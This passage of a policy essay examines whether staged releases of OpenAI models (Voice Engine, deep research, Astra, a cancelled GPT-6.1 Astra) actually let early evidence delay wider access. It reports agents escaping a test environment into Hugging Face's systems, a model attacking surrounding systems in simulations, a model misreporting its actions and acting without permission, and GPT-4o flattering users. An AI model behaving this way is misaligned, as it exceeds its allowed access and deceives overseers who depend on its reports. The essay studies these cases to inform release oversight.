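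OpenAI named two safeguards that it thought should accompany any broad release: a check that the original speaker had knowingly added their voice, and a list that blocked voices too similar to those of prominent people. It did not say how well either had to work, but these conditions were more specific than any it had set for DALL-E 2 or GPT-2.

In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to what OpenAI now called Custom Voices, the name it had planned to use in March 2024. OpenAI still limited access to eligible customers, which it said was for safety. In its current developer guide, OpenAI tells organisations that want to copy a voice to contact its sales team. The speaker must record a set consent sentence, and the voice in that recording must match the sample. This meets the first condition in some form, though a forger could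 perhaps fake that recording too with another company's tool. OpenAI doesn't mention a list of blocked voices in the guide. Any API customer can create a new voice from a written description, without recording anyone.

Voice Engine is therefore an example of an early stage that stayed narrow, for more than two and a half years so far. It also influenced another product, since OpenAI limited GPT-4o's speech to preset voices and called this consistent with its approach to Voice Engine. But the reason for the restriction came from people OpenAI consulted about a known danger, and none of the published evidence came from the ten developers' use of the tool. Selling only through a sales team also suits a company that wants large customers, so safety may not be the only reason the restriction has lasted.

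### The explanation OpenAI withdrew for deep research

When OpenAI opened its deep research agent to Plus subscribers in February 2025, it kept the model out of its API. In the original system card, it linked this decision to persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API* quotes the card's statement that OpenAI was "only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API" while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion.

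OpenAI soon took this back. It told TechCrunch that it had worded the card incorrectly and that its persuasion research was separate from its API plans, and then it changed the card.

The evidence about persuasion came from laboratory tests. In one, people rated arguments written by the model and by users of a Reddit forum where members ask others to change their minds. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings and found that its models' arguments had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. In another, the model played a con artist and persuaded GPT-4o to hand over money in 36 per cent of conversations. OpenAI had also found that influence operations on its platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which such tests don't capture. This finding came from real use, but OpenAI did not attribute it to deep research's early subscribers.

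In April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing new models for persuasion before release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning, and monitoring after release. OpenAI then offered deep research to developers in a first version dated 26 June in its documentation, four months after the system card. The announcement, *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, did not mention persuasion.

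The delay does not show that a finding held back the release. If persuasion was the reason, OpenAI lifted the restriction after dropping the test rather than after publishing a better result. Otherwise, OpenAI never gave the actual reason.

The practical danger was probably modest. One developer on OpenAI's forum reported using about a million tokens of input and a million of output on each of several math questions, which would cost $50 per question at OpenAI's prices for the larger model. Most reports presumably cost far less, but mass persuasion would still have been expensive. By then, Perplexity also offered a rival deep research service through its own API.

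### Astra delayed, and its successor cancelled

OpenAI's stronger cases date from 2026. In July, its agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of hacking concerns.

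The tests gave OpenAI good reason to wait. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in a test involving 20 serious browser flaws, Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about. By 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards attacked surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did so in none.

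OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to add customers of its Daybreak Blue programme later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that OpenAI set these limits knowing they would also stop some legitimate work by people defending their systems.

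This delay changed the safeguards and the date, but OpenAI had almost settled on a release before the delay began. On 7 August, the day of the company's warning, Altman wrote that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available and that it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few" (Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be ‘Generally Available’* (2026)).

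OpenAI had planned to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but dropped it on 28 September after internal tests. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. It was also less honest about which actions it had taken, and more inclined to continue without permission or use outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

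The cancellation is persuasive because it was expensive and badly timed, coming a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI also had a natural standard in the model customers were already using, and the new model did worse on both counts. The case shows that a safety finding can stop a release, but because the evidence came from OpenAI's own researchers, it doesn't show that an access stage can.

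An episode at OpenAI that July comes closer. The company had given a small number of its own staff a model built for very long tasks. In ordinary use, they ran into failures that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused their access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company used the failures to write new tests, improve the model's training and add monitoring of whole tasks before it restored limited access. The users were employees, though, so OpenAI could interrupt their work without disappointing any customers.

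### Why early stages rarely stop a release

A developer usually chooses the early users, sets the date of the next stage and decides what to publish, so it can go ahead with a release despite warnings. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in 2025, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The formal tests looked good, and so did trials comparing the responses of users who had the update with those of users who didn't. OpenAI later wrote that it had to decide whether to hold the update back because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update, then had to withdraw it because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

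The testers had not named flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it, so it was an understandable mistake to trust good figures over the testers' vague unease. But early testers are most useful for noticing problems that nobody has yet learned to measure, and that benefit is lost if only a measurement can delay a launch.

Testers may also hesitate to criticise a developer in public because they risk losing their place in the next preview. Livox had used Voice Engine without paying and hoped for a version that worked offline. Nothing suggests that its chief executive held anything back, but a company in that position has little to gain by publicising faults. Artists testing Sora did protest, but they also leaked access to it, so OpenAI's decision to shut them out is weak evidence of how it would treat criticism alone.

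Outsiders who don't depend on the developer's favour are freer to put problems on record, but their independence doesn't give them a say in the release. The researcher who paid $200 to attack Operator didn't need an invitation, and Britain's AI Security Institute has government backing. The institute repeatedly defeated GPT-5.6's safeguards, but OpenAI still released the model.

Competition adds to the pressure to release. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The critic Gary Marcus argued that this showed competition, not safety, governed the company's decisions. Such a clause is defensible, because withholding a model protects few people once they can get an equivalent elsewhere, as OpenAI found when others copied GPT-2. But any developer can justify a release by pointing to a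 rival's. A company withholding voice cloning, for example, could point to xAI, which already lets customers copy a voice from a clip of up to two minutes.

Anthropic once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain abilities in its models, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios. In August, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Both companies were preparing to go public. In those conditions, a developer can calculate what it would lose by waiting but mostly can't calculate the benefit.

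### The developers' reply

Developers answer that they learn things from gradual exposure that they can't learn from any laboratory test. In its deep research system card, OpenAI called its tests a lower bound on what a model could do and said that watching people use the model would improve OpenAI's understanding. The July episode and Bing's long conversations support this argument. Even a researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, thought that persuasion was hard to assess before release and that handling it through terms of service was reasonable.

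They also argue that a release doesn't have to be all or nothing. A company that hosts its model can tighten a filter, restrict suspicious accounts or switch off one feature while everyone else keeps using the model. OpenAI released Astra with monitors that can stop a task when the model seems to exceed its instructions, and with stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations worked the same way. For many faults this is better than a delay, because it protects people without taking away a useful product.

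The reply is right about why early access is useful, but it doesn't show when a developer should add more users. The value of learning from a thousand people doesn't by itself justify admitting a million. Adjusting safeguards after people have access works best for harms that are frequent, visible and small. It helps less with rare disasters, fraud against people who never use the product, or models whose weights are already public.

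### Rules that would make the next stage depend on evidence

Several proposals and rules would limit a developer's freedom to widen access, though they ask for very different things.

| Proposal or rule | What must happen before more people get access | Has anyone adopted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion by Stanford researchers, 2021 | Outside audits during a staged release, under an independent board | OpenAI and Anthropic use outside testers but have no such board |
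| Partnership on AI's guidance, 2023 | The developer gains confidence in its handling of risks while access is restricted | Voluntary; resembles what OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient for the model's level of risk | OpenAI applied it to Astra |
| European Union's Code of Practice, 2025 | The developer finds the risk acceptable by criteria it has set in advance | Companies that sign it |
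| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners receive the model | Voluntary, with an unpublished framework |

The Stanford suggestion would do the most to make the review independent, since the people judging the evidence would not profit from the launch. It would also be the hardest to carry out. Auditors would need access to logs and unreleased safeguards, and a board would need legal authority to do more than advise. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board reportedly did nothing when Bing misbehaved. A board of outsiders might have objected, but it could not have stopped the launch without that authority.

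The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, advises developers to start their most capable models with restricted access. The advice is sound, but a developer can decide for itself when it is confident enough to widen access, so the guidance is almost impossible to break.

OpenAI's own framework is stricter on paper, requiring the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has adequate safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI paused some of the work, continued smaller training under tighter controls, and then judged its new safeguards sufficient. The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did, which can't be shown for most voluntary promises. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided whether the safeguards were sufficient, and it can also remove a risk from the list. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology,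 told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their systems came close to posing them.

The European code at least requires a company to commit itself beforehand, which gives regulators something to compare with its conduct. But a company can comply without running a preview. The American order gives outsiders an early look at a model but sets no result that the model must achieve before public release.

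None of these rules sets a standard that early use must meet before a developer admits more people. A simple standard could work, such as a promise to expand an agent's preview only if it makes serious mistakes in fewer than one task in 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident of that, the company would need about 3,000 typical tasks without a serious mistake, which a few hundred users could complete in a week. An outside auditor could check the logs and decide what counted as serious. Testing for much rarer failures would require a far larger trial, so for the gravest dangers a preview could never replace tests done before anyone gets access.
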